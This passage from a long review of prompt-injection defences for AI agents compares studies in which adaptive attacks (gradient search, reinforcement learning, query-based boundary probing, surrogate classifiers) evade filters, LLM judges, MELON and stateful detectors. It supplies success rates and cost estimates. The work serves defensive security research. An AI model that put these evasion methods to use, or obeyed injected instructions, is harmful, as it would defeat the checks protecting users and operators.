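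The researchers drew 100 cases at random from the InjecAgent benchmark. In half of them the attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action, such as making a payment, and in the other half to fetch private data and send it out. The cases contain only 52 distinct attacks and 16 user scenarios, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The agents were two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Vicuna relied on instructions in its prompt to use tools, while Llama had been trained specifically to use them. The delimiters and the repeated request didn't suit Llama's fixed message format, so the researchers tested it with only six of the defences.

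The attacker has white-box access to the agent, the defence and all the prompts. An automated search adds a string of tokens next to the malicious instruction and uses the models' gradients to improve the string. If the defence is a classifier or an LLM judge, the string has two jobs. For the LLM judge, which runs on the same model as the agent, the search minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

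L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack falls as the target model becomes more likely to use the attacker's tool, and L_detect falls as the check becomes more likely to accept the text. Protect AI's classifier divides text into tokens differently from the agents, so for that check the search alternates between the two losses. Either way, the search aims for a text in both set A (texts that redirect the target model) and set B (texts that the check accepts).

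Every adaptive attack made the agent carry out the attacker's task in more than half of the 100 cases. Without any defence, the original attacks had succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Further training had cut the success rate on Vicuna to 12%, but this protection also failed once the attacker adapted.

Adapting the attacks made the checks much less effective. Protect AI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama. The LLM judge caught 34% of the original attacks on Vicuna and 72% of those on Llama, but none or almost none of the adaptive attacks.

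The perplexity filter caught none of the original attacks, which were in ordinary English. It flagged 65% of the strings produced by a search that ignored the filter, and attacks using these strings succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. When the researchers switched to a search that keeps its strings fluent, the filter flagged 1% of them, and the success rates rose to 76% on Vicuna and 61% on Llama.

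### What the first study leaves open

Recall measures the checks' performance better than attack success rate does here, because the added string both hides the attack and makes it more powerful. In a small extra test on AgentDojo, the search raised the number of successful attacks on an undefended agent from 1 to 9 out of 16. A higher success rate against a defended agent therefore reflects both a weaker check and a stronger attack.

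Zhan and colleagues write that their attacks consistently succeed more than half the time, but in the same extra test, on AgentDojo, the adaptive attack beat the LLM judge in only 5 of the 16 cases and the added warning in 7. They suspect that longer inputs made the search harder, since AgentDojo's average over 3,800 tokens and InjecAgent's about 1,000. The test had too few cases to estimate the size of this effect.

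The attacks could have been stronger. The search targeted only the agent's first action, but stealing data takes two. Averaged across the defences, adaptive attacks on Vicuna succeeded in 90% of harmful-action cases and 68% of data-stealing cases. A search that also targeted the second action might have done better.

The study also does not measure how much the defences interfere with normal use. A check that blocked every text would have had perfect recall, and the results would not have shown its false positives. Some of the apparent protection on Vicuna arose because repeating the user's request made the agent produce more malformed output, which the study counts as a failed attack.

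### Attacks built for one defence

Zhan and colleagues also tested each set of strings against the defences it was not built for. The strings usually worked best against the defence they were built for. The advantage was large for Protect AI's classifier, the perplexity filter, paraphrasing, the repeated request and the further training.

This cross-evaluation is some of the best evidence that knowing the particular defence helps an attacker. All the strings came from related search methods, so computing power alone is unlikely to explain why the matching attack did so much better. A developer who takes a strong automated attack from another paper and runs it unchanged has not run an adaptive test, however much computing time the attack uses. The perplexity filter, for example, would have looked fairly good if tested only against strings that were not designed to evade it.

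An attacker who guesses wrongly about the defence would lose much of this advantage. The study doesn't show how much someone who rewrites whole emails by hand would lose, because its attacker only added strings of tokens.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked a wider range of defences, twelve in all. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the target model to resist attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Two of the twelve are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, so the study isn't only about prompt injection.

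The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient-based methods use a model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it when its texts work. Search-based methods keep a pool of candidate texts, have a language model rewrite the promising ones and score the results. In human red-teaming, people watch how the system responds and revise their texts by hand.

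No defence faced all four attacks. For each one, the researchers picked whichever attack they thought most likely to work. This is a suitable way to test whether a defence can be broken, but not to rank attacks or defences fairly. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can earn a high score without achieving its goal. One such attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target model more likely to echo it.

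Many of the defences failed almost completely. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that alter the prompt, but the search raised this to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against two other trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

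The study reports attack success rates above 90% for most of the twelve defences, though people often say it was all of them. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) repeats the claim correctly. One clear exception is PIGuard, a classifier trained to avoid false alarms on harmless text that resembles an attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model, the search beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios, which is still a poor result for a security measure but not a near-total failure.

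### Four filters in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The results for the four filters bear most directly on single-mechanism defences. Protect AI's classifier, PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are small trained classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static test used the benchmark's standard attack wording. In the adaptive test, the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and received the filter's verdict and confidence score as well as the target model's output. A scenario counts as a successful attack if any text makes the model carry out the attacker's task. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the filter in place.

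| Filter | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

In the first row, where there was no filter to evade, adaptation raised the attack's success against Gemini from 30% to 100%, so the standard wording was a weak attack. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor had hardly reduced the static rate. This suggests that a rise from 26% to 94% is not the collapse of a good filter, and that most of the rise for these two filters comes from better attacks on the target model.

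PIGuard is the clearest example of evasion, since it stopped every static attack but adaptive attacks succeeded in 71% of scenarios. Protect AI's classifier, which had halved the success rate of static attacks, is a weaker example.

A determined attacker succeeded in 29 fewer scenarios per 100 with PIGuard in place than with no filter. The reduction was 10 each for Protect AI and Model Armor, and 6 for Prompt Guard 2.

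PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. An office would probably switch off a filter that made its assistant fail that often. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' small signs of robustness would remain if operators tuned the filters to an acceptable false positive rate. They didn't test this, so it is still unknown how much of PIGuard's advantage depends on overblocking.

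In the researchers' own figures, Prompt Guard 2 reduced Gemini's usefulness by only two percentage points, which doesn't support their claim that all the filters substantially reduce the agent's usefulness. Prompt Guard 2 also gave very little protection. The results for the four products roughly fit the premise that an operator can't block much more without also blocking harmless text, though Protect AI's classifier reduced usefulness as much as PIGuard did and protected less.

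### The target model matters as much as the filter

The search did worse when OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was the target. The table gives adaptive success rates for the same filters in front of three models.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 94% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 61% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 94% | 99% | 75% |
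| Model Armor | 90% | 82% | 56% |

With GPT-5 Mini and no filter, the standard attack wording never succeeded, but the search found a working text in three-quarters of scenarios. The agent would have scored perfectly on a static test despite having serious weaknesses. GPT-5 Mini on its own still did better than Gemini behind three of the four filters, so switching to GPT-5 Mini could protect a Gemini user more than adding one of those three filters.

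Model Armor's 90% figure applies only to Gemini. The filter did noticeably better with the other two models, as one would expect if an attack has to both evade the filter and redirect the model. Fewer texts can redirect a more resistant model, and the filter may catch a larger share of them.

The 81% for Protect AI is six points higher than the figure for GPT-5 Mini without a filter, but the two figures come from different sets of scenarios. Protect AI's classifier sometimes mistook the secret the attacker was trying to steal for an attack and removed it, which made the theft impossible. The researchers excluded those scenarios for this filter only, which could explain why GPT-5 Mini appears easier to attack with the filter than without it.

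Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger query budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because the search usually stopped improving long before it ran out of queries. They suggest running many searches in parallel instead of one long one, which might help because the results varied a lot from run to run.

### DataSentinel against a trained attacker

Nasr and colleagues used a different test for DataSentinel, the known-answer detector that blocks a text when a hidden secret is missing from the detector's output. They followed its developers' protocol and used two language tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The target model's instructions specified one task, and the attacker tried to make the model perform the other without triggering the detector.

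The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and it had the method section of the DataSentinel paper. Its first attempts were simple and all failed. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final attacks evaded the detector every time, and the target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as with no defence.

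That 80% measures how well the model did the attacker's task, not a success rate over scenarios, so it isn't directly comparable with the filters' 71% or 94%. The test also covered only two tasks from a suite of seven. But Choudhary and colleagues got similar results on more tasks by hand, without automated search, so the weakness doesn't depend on one attack method.

### Counting scenarios and counting submissions

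At first, the figures for human attackers look much less alarming. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. For each defence, the organisers chose one AgentDojo scenario and ran it with and without the defence. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded in the Prompt Guard 2 scenario.

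| Target model | No filter | Prompt Guard 2 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% | +14.5 |
| Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% | +7.4 |
| Command A Reasoning | 5.4% | 12.0% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 4.7% | 7.8% | +3.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning | 0.6% | 1.0% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.1 |

Most submissions failed, but in five of the six pairs they succeeded more often when the filter was on. Protect AI's classifier shows the same odd pattern. With one version of Gemini, the success rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5%.

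A filter that only removes text can hardly make an attack more persuasive, so the difference probably comes from the participants. Shorter successful texts scored more points, so anyone who had found a working text had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it. A few such people could raise the success rate for a whole challenge. Beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly lower it. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it warns that a competition's average is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

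People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But up to several hundred people worked on each scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, so the comparison doesn't establish that people are better attackers than programs.

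The two kinds of figure are compatible. If each of 800 tries had an independent 0.35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

The same filter could then have an attack success rate of 94% per scenario and about 0.34% per submission. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows that both figures can be correct and still differ widely.

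The paper reports that competition participants beat every challenge, yet it lists a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 in the Protect AI scenario, both with and without the filter. These results are consistent only if fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded, a rate that would round down to 0.0%.

In a later and much larger competition, attacks again succeeded rarely but worked against every model. Gray Swan, the organiser, reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know* that participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. A little over 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%.

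### Are such budgets realistic?

Real attackers may never get 800 tries. The supplier who wants a price list at the top of a summary would attract attention long before the 800th email, and would not see the filter's score after each one. On this view, the adaptive figures apply to a laboratory attacker who has little in common with the people who send malicious emails.

Damianakis and Psounis call the conditions of their adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because their attacker knows the user's task and can try repeatedly. They point out that a real attacker rarely knows the target system and risks being caught with every failed attempt. They do not present their attack success rates as estimates of real-world risk.

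Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break it. As in cryptography, they assume an adversary with ample computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the design rather than the limits of one attacker. They accept that a defence may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but breaking encryption would take more computation than any existing technology can supply. They argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in a day, its users shouldn't count on difficulty to protect them.

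The reply is convincing about computing power. Zhan and colleagues needed about half an hour on one processor to find each string. In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, one attempt took between 0.6 and 14.5 processor-seconds, including any training, depending on the attack program. At those rates, 800 attempts would take between eight minutes and a little over three hours on one processor.

It does not fully answer the point about exposure, because even an attacker who can buy more computing time can't easily make repeated attempts on somebody else's inbox without being noticed. The large budgets are realistic mainly for an attacker who can test in private and then send the victim one finished email. Whether that email still works depends on how closely the test setup matches the victim's system.

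The scenario figures are therefore most useful to operators who hold something that attackers would work persistently to steal. The low rates per submission are more relevant to protection against opportunists, where Nasr and colleagues agree that filters have practical value. A test in which most attackers give up early will still overstate the safety of a system targeted by one patient attacker.

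### Do newer models change the picture?

The models in both studies are now old. Vicuna-7B was a weak agent even in 2025, and developers have since trained their models specifically against prompt injection. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models released in 2026. Its attacker has no access to the target model's internals. It starts from a set of known disguises for an instruction, observes what the agent does, and has a language model revise the text up to seven times per disguise on AgentDojo and up to ten on InjecAgent. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

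| Target model | AgentDojo, static | AgentDojo, adaptive | InjecAgent, static | InjecAgent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

Adaptation still helped the attacker against every model, but much less on AgentDojo than in the 2025 search. The AgentDojo attacker was also weaker. It revised its texts with an 8-billion-parameter language model, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries. Adaptation helped more on InjecAgent, but the attacker used a different model there, so comparing the two halves of the table doesn't show which benchmark is harder.

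The most surprising result came from AgentDojo's injection detector, a small trained classifier. With the detector in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, static attacks succeeded in 3.3% of cases and adaptive attacks in only 4.1%. In the 2025 study, the success rate against Protect AI's classifier, which is the same kind of defence, rose from 15% with static attacks to 90% with adaptive ones.

Better models can't fully explain the result, because the same attacks succeeded in nearly half of cases on DeepSeek with no detector. The attacker's knowledge is a more likely reason. The 2025 search received the filter's score after every query and could use it to move towards the boundary, whereas this attacker saw only the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also say the experiment tests whether optimised texts still work once the defences are on, which suggests that the search was aimed mainly at the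 agent. If so, the experiment is close to a static test of the detector. The result is consistent with the idea that knowing the boundary is what makes evasion easy, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

The researchers also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They fully achieved five of nine goals, compared with one when they inserted a plain instruction. The agent ran on MiniMax-M2.1 instead of an Anthropic model, and it approved every action automatically. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to revise its texts. None of the three attempts to make lasting changes to files fully succeeded.

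The evidence on web-browsing agents is less reassuring. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections that a deployed browsing agent had encountered on real websites up to September 2026. When they replayed these texts unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a program revised each text based on how the agent had responded, the success rate rose to an average of 78.8% across the agents tested and 95.4% in the worst case. The attacker had a private sandbox that it could reset after every failure, so the objection about exposure applies here too. Even so, the replay test alone would have badly underestimated how vulnerable these agents are to an attacker who adapts.

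*BrowseSafe++* also tests recent models as judges, in a static test with equal numbers of attacked and harmless web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the prompted models, but it flagged about 14% of the harmless pages in HTML form. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of them, but its scores imply that it caught roughly 80% of the attacks, against about 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Even the strongest general models still trade missed attacks against false alarms. A purpose-built classifier with 0.8 billion parameters did better than either, with false alarms on 1.4% of the HTML pages, though it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while working on a task.

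Even adaptive tests can miss weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to a single family of techniques, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same techniques but evidently didn't explore them thoroughly. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker didn't find the model's weakest point.

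## How much must the attacker know?

Munirathinam's claim is about attackers who have access to the decision boundary. An attacker can learn about a boundary by studying how the defence works or by observing how it responds to particular texts, and many attackers can do only one of these. For example, a supplier who attacks by email may have read every paper on the filter but never learn whether it blocked their message. Another attacker may not know that a filter exists but can still rewrite an email until it works.

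### What each level of access is worth

An attacker with white-box access can score any number of texts in private. If the operator keeps the threshold secret, the attacker can aim for a score well below any likely threshold, although the extra changes this requires may weaken the attack.

An attacker with score access must submit each text but can measure partial progress. If a rewrite lowers the supplier's score from 0.81 to 0.74, the attacker knows the rewrite helped, even though a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks both versions.

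With label-only access, those two versions look like identical failures. If the attacker expects the check to block a text with probability p, the average information in the verdict, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If the attacker expects the defence to block a text with probability p, seeing the verdict provides on average 1 bit of information when p = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when p = 0.99. Testing texts far from the boundary therefore gives the attacker very little information.

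An attacker who sees only a classifier's verdicts can still evade it. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, attacked two commercial classifiers that screen conversations for biological misuse. Their automated search evaded Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries ($330) and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 after about 800,000 queries ($210). People had earlier spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Constitutional Classifiers and found only one jailbreak that worked on every test question.

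These attacks were jailbreaks, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and although the classifiers flagged many of their queries, their accounts were exempt from bans. Still, the result shows that verdicts can be enough to evade large neural networks, whereas Lowd and Meek's theorem covers only linear classifiers.

An attacker with no feedback has to send a finished text without refining it against the defence. Static tests come closest to this situation, and a check can do very well in them. PIGuard, for example, stopped every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

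### MELON, with and without inside knowledge

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence that detects injections from an agent's actions instead of from the incoming text. The system runs the agent twice on the same emails and web pages, once with the user's task and once with a neutral task of summarising the material and carrying out any instructions in it.

Suppose an email contains an order to forward a contract. If the agent tries to forward the contract in both runs, the order probably came from the email, because the user's request was missing from one of them. The system then stops the agent before it acts. The alarm goes off when any tool call c from the user's run closely resembles any call h from the neutral run:

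sim(c, h) > 0.8

Here sim measures how close the two calls are in meaning. MELON compares only tool calls, so it would miss the supplier's request to appear at the top of the summary. Of 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, 48 worked through the agent's written reply.

In the researchers' static tests, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2% on GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.3% on Llama-3.3 70B. It roughly doubles the cost of running the model and raised false alarms on 9% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o. They argue that all of the flagged tasks were risky because the user had told the agent to follow unverified instructions from an outside source.

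Nasr and colleagues point out that MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing about the neutral task. They ran their search against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B, once with no information about the defence and once with full knowledge of the paper and the code.

| Attack on Llama-3.3 70B behind MELON | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Static | 23% |
| Adaptive, without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Adaptive, with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

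Knowing the design helped the attacker but was not necessary. Searching with feedback added 53 percentage points to the success rate of static attacks, and knowing the design added another 19. The uninformed attacker found, by chance, texts that the agent obeyed only while working on the user's task, whereas the informed attacker quickly learned to write them deliberately.

The comparison covers only one model, and the search's results varied a lot from run to run. The static attack success rate of 23% is also much higher than in Zhu and colleagues' own tests on this model, where no static attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. The two groups used different sets of scenarios, and their versions of MELON may have differed too.

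MELON hindered the participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition, who lacked this knowledge. With MELON on, a smaller share of their submissions succeeded in five of six model settings. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

### How many tries did the attacks need?

For each combination of defence and model, Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries before the search first succeeded.

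| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14 | 58 |
| Protect AI | 30 | 22 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 46 | 45 | 82 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 21 | 22 | 45 |
| Model Armor | 22 | 22 | 76 |
| MELON | 20 | 13 | 110 |

The median number of queries ranges from 13 to 110, few enough for a patient person to send by hand. But these medians exclude every scenario in which the search had found nothing after 800 queries, which makes the stronger combinations of defence and model look weaker than they were. With PIGuard in front of GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 49% of scenarios, so the median over all scenarios would be above 800 instead of 82.

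The attacker spent much of the effort redirecting the target model. The search took 13 queries against Gemini with no defence and 21 with Prompt Guard 2, so the filter added only about eight queries.

These counts are thousands of times smaller than those of Davies and colleagues, partly because Nasr and colleagues' search received the filter's score and the target model's output as well as the verdict. The goals also differed, since Davies and colleagues wanted one text that would work with many harmful requests, while Nasr and colleagues needed a text for a single scenario.

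### Learning from a different classifier

An attacker who can't examine a defence may be able to examine a similar one. Hackett and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, a closed product that returns only a verdict. They used Protect AI's open classifier to work out which words in a prompt mattered most to its verdict, changed those words, and sent the results to Azure.

The share of prompts that evaded Azure rose from 63% to 72% with TextFooler, a word-level method, but fell from 62.2% to 61.6% with Pruthi, another word-level method. Seven of the eight methods improved, by 1 to 10 percentage points.

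The gain is larger than it looks, because Azure had already missed 41% of the unaltered prompts. If those prompts also evaded it afterwards, TextFooler defeated an extra 22% of the prompts without the open classifier and an extra 31% with it. The attacker still received Azure's verdicts on unlimited queries, so the experiment doesn't show how well the open classifier would work without them. Like the study's main results, these figures measure only evasion.

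If no similar classifier is available, an attacker can try to build one from a product's visible decisions. Yao and colleagues did this for the content guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their copies matched the hidden rules at a rate above 0.92 and cost less than $85 in fees.

### Secrecy and randomisation

Keeping a check's design secret therefore slows an attacker down and prevents some attacks, but an operator can't count on the secrecy lasting. Secrets specific to one installation may be more reliable. Munirathinam argues that defences that rely on such secrets, such as a private record of each sender's suspicious messages, are strictly stronger than those that rely only on published code.

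An operator can also move the boundary at random, for example by drawing a new threshold for every email. Davies and colleagues assume a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same verdict on the same text. If verdicts vary, an attacker has to repeat each test and average the results. If one version of an email passes 50% of the time and another passes 55%, the attacker would have to send each about 800 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

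But randomness also means that a blocked email may get through if the attacker resends it. If the threshold varies so that the email passes 5% of the time, sending it 60 times gives a 95% chance that at least one copy gets through.

MELON's developers propose a related idea, which is to average the results of n different neutral tasks. If μ is the average similarity between an attack's actions in the user's run and the neutral runs, and θ is the threshold, the chance of missing the attack is at most

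exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the formula gives about 0.0003. It assumes that the neutral runs are independent and that μ exceeds θ. An attacker who knows the method can try to lower μ by writing text that has no effect during neutral tasks. If μ falls below θ, adding more neutral tasks makes a miss more likely.

### Rate limits

A query limit works best against attackers who get little information from each query. At 100 queries a day, a search that needs 660,000 queries would take 18 years, while one that needs 110 would finish on the second day.

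Limits usually apply to each account, so their strength depends on how hard it is to open another. Requiring a valid credit card or phone number makes signing up harder for attackers, but also for honest customers.

### Detecting the search itself

An attacker searching for a boundary usually sends many similar queries, and an operator can look for that pattern. This is called stateful detection because the system records past queries instead of judging each one alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed an early version for image classifiers. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account and raises an alarm if the average distance is too small. They set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

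In tests by Chen and colleagues, a standard attack with label-only access needed about 14,700 queries to produce one successful image, setting off 288 alarms in the process. If the operator closes an account at every alarm, the attacker needs 288 accounts. Their best adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time and still set off 97 alarms.

Closing an account also gives the attacker information about what the detector classifies as similar. Chen and colleagues estimated this at about 5.6 bits per account, too little to reconstruct the detector without thousands of accounts. An operator could reduce it to at most 4.4 bits by closing an account only when its query count reached the next power of two, but the attacker might then need only half as many accounts.

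That estimate was too reassuring. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke four stateful defences, including the 2019 one. Some of the newer designs compared queries from all accounts, so opening more accounts did not help the attacker. The best attacks' success rates rose from near zero to almost 100%. The attacker needed much less information than a full copy of the detector would provide. They did not know which defence was in use, or whether there was one, but learned from rejections how different two queries had to be for both to be accepted.

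Making the detector stricter produces more false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off as fundamental and derives upper limits on how many attack queries a stateful defence can detect.

### Stateful detection for language models

The trade-off is harder to manage for text because ordinary users often send similar requests. An office inbox, for example, contains many invoices and newsletters that are nearly identical.

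Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, built a stateful defence around an LLM judge that screens harmful requests. The attacker receives only verdicts, while the system groups queries from all users by meaning. Once a group has five members, a second language model examines a sample of them. If it decides the group is an attack, the system blocks every later query that falls into that group.

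On 35 harmful requests, the defence cut the success rate of Davies and colleagues' attack from 77% to 0%, and that of another automated attack from 80% to 9%. The researchers then adapted both attacks in two ways. Making related queries look unrelated, so that no group grew large enough for review, raised the success rates to 97% and 100%. Misleading the model that reviews the groups raised both to 100%.

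Knowing the defence's settings again made only a modest difference. The 97% rate was for an attacker who measured similarity with the same model as the defender. With three other models, the rate was 89% to 91%, a difference of two or three requests out of 35.

The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the judge alone. An attacker could make this worse by mixing harmful requests with ordinary questions on one topic until the system blocked that topic for everyone. Sending 250 such queries, 0.1% of all traffic, raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points.

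Sabolić and colleagues attacked only their own versions of the defence, which used general-purpose models instead of specially trained classifiers. They also tested jailbreaks, and counted an attack as successful if the defence let the request through, regardless of how the target model would have responded.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a narrower system that links similar queries within one session to catch repeated attempts to extract an application's system prompt. AdvGuard first checks each query alone, then looks for unusually strong similarity across the session. A record of one session would not by itself connect attempts from different accounts.

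### What the sender of an email can observe

In indirect injection, a real attacker usually gets much less feedback than the attackers in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the emails or web pages an agent retrieves but can't observe the model's inputs or outputs. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, both the search and the human participants got feedback after every try.

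If the supplier hears nothing after sending an email, the filter may have blocked it, the target model may have ignored the instruction, or the worker may not have asked for a summary that day. Each explanation calls for a different change to the email, and the supplier can't tell from the silence which one is right.

If the injected instruction makes the assistant send data to the attacker's server, as in Adversa AI's attack on Grok, the attacker learns that the attack worked. But if it fails, the attacker still can't tell which part of the system stopped it.

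The supplier can get around much of this by testing privately on its own subscription. But those tests won't include the worker's other emails or the exact wording of the worker's request, and the employer may have chosen a different threshold. If the assistant's provider runs the filter, a stateful detector might also notice the tests. It could not detect tests that the supplier ran on a downloaded copy of an open classifier.

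## Does combining several checks help?

An operator can run several checks and block an email if any of them flags it. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 5%.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. For two checks with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the formula is:

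P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With m = 0.05, a correlation of only 0.2 gives 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent checks.

Combining checks also increases false alarms. If each of two checks wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails, independently of the other, the pair flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. An office that receives 1,000 harmless emails a day would lose about 98 of them, or about 226 with five such checks. To keep the total at 5%, the operator would have to raise both thresholds until each check flagged only about 2.5% of harmless emails, and each would then miss more attacks. A fair test compares the pair with a single check that has the same total false positive rate.

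An operator can also use a check that needs little compute to decide which emails a more compute-intensive one will examine. This system blocks an email only if both checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.25% and misses rise to 9.75%.

### Misses that the attacker chooses

A second check can only remove texts from the accepted set, so a pair of checks is at least as hard to evade as either check alone. But an adaptive attacker searches for texts that pass both checks, and needs only one that the target model follows. If 10,000 rewrites of an instruction would redirect the model and 0.25% of them pass both checks, the attacker has 25 usable rewrites.

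How long an attacker takes to find an input that evades both checks depends on the feedback. If the attacker sees only one verdict for the pair, and each try has an independent 0.25% chance of success, it takes 400 tries on average. If the attacker can test each check separately, and the changes that evade one don't affect the other, each takes about 20 tries, or 40 in total. In practice, the changes do interfere with each other. A rewording that lowers a classifier's score may make an LLM judge more likely to flag it, or may stop the target model from following the instruction.

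Research on altered images provides an early test of such combinations. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017), Warren He and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked three combined defences. The designers of two had chosen parts meant to complement each other, and the third joined three unrelated detectors. An adaptive attacker who knew how the parts worked defeated all three with only slight changes to the images. The result shows that different detection methods can miss many of the same altered images once someone searches for them. It doesn't show that a combination of strong checks would fail, because the separate parts were also weak against adaptive attacks.

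### A competition with five defence settings

The best public evidence on combined checks for prompt injection comes from a competition run by researchers at Microsoft and several other institutions, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025). Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Each submission was an email meant to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not asked for, with a specified recipient and content. At the hardest of four levels, the message had to contain a confidential figure from another email.

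Three of the five defence settings used one check each. The first was Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a text classifier, and the second was an LLM judge. The third, TaskTracker, compares a language model's internal activity before and after it processes the emails and flags changes that suggest a new task. The fourth used spotlighting, a prevention method that marks the emails as data and tells the target model not to follow instructions inside them. The fifth combined all four.

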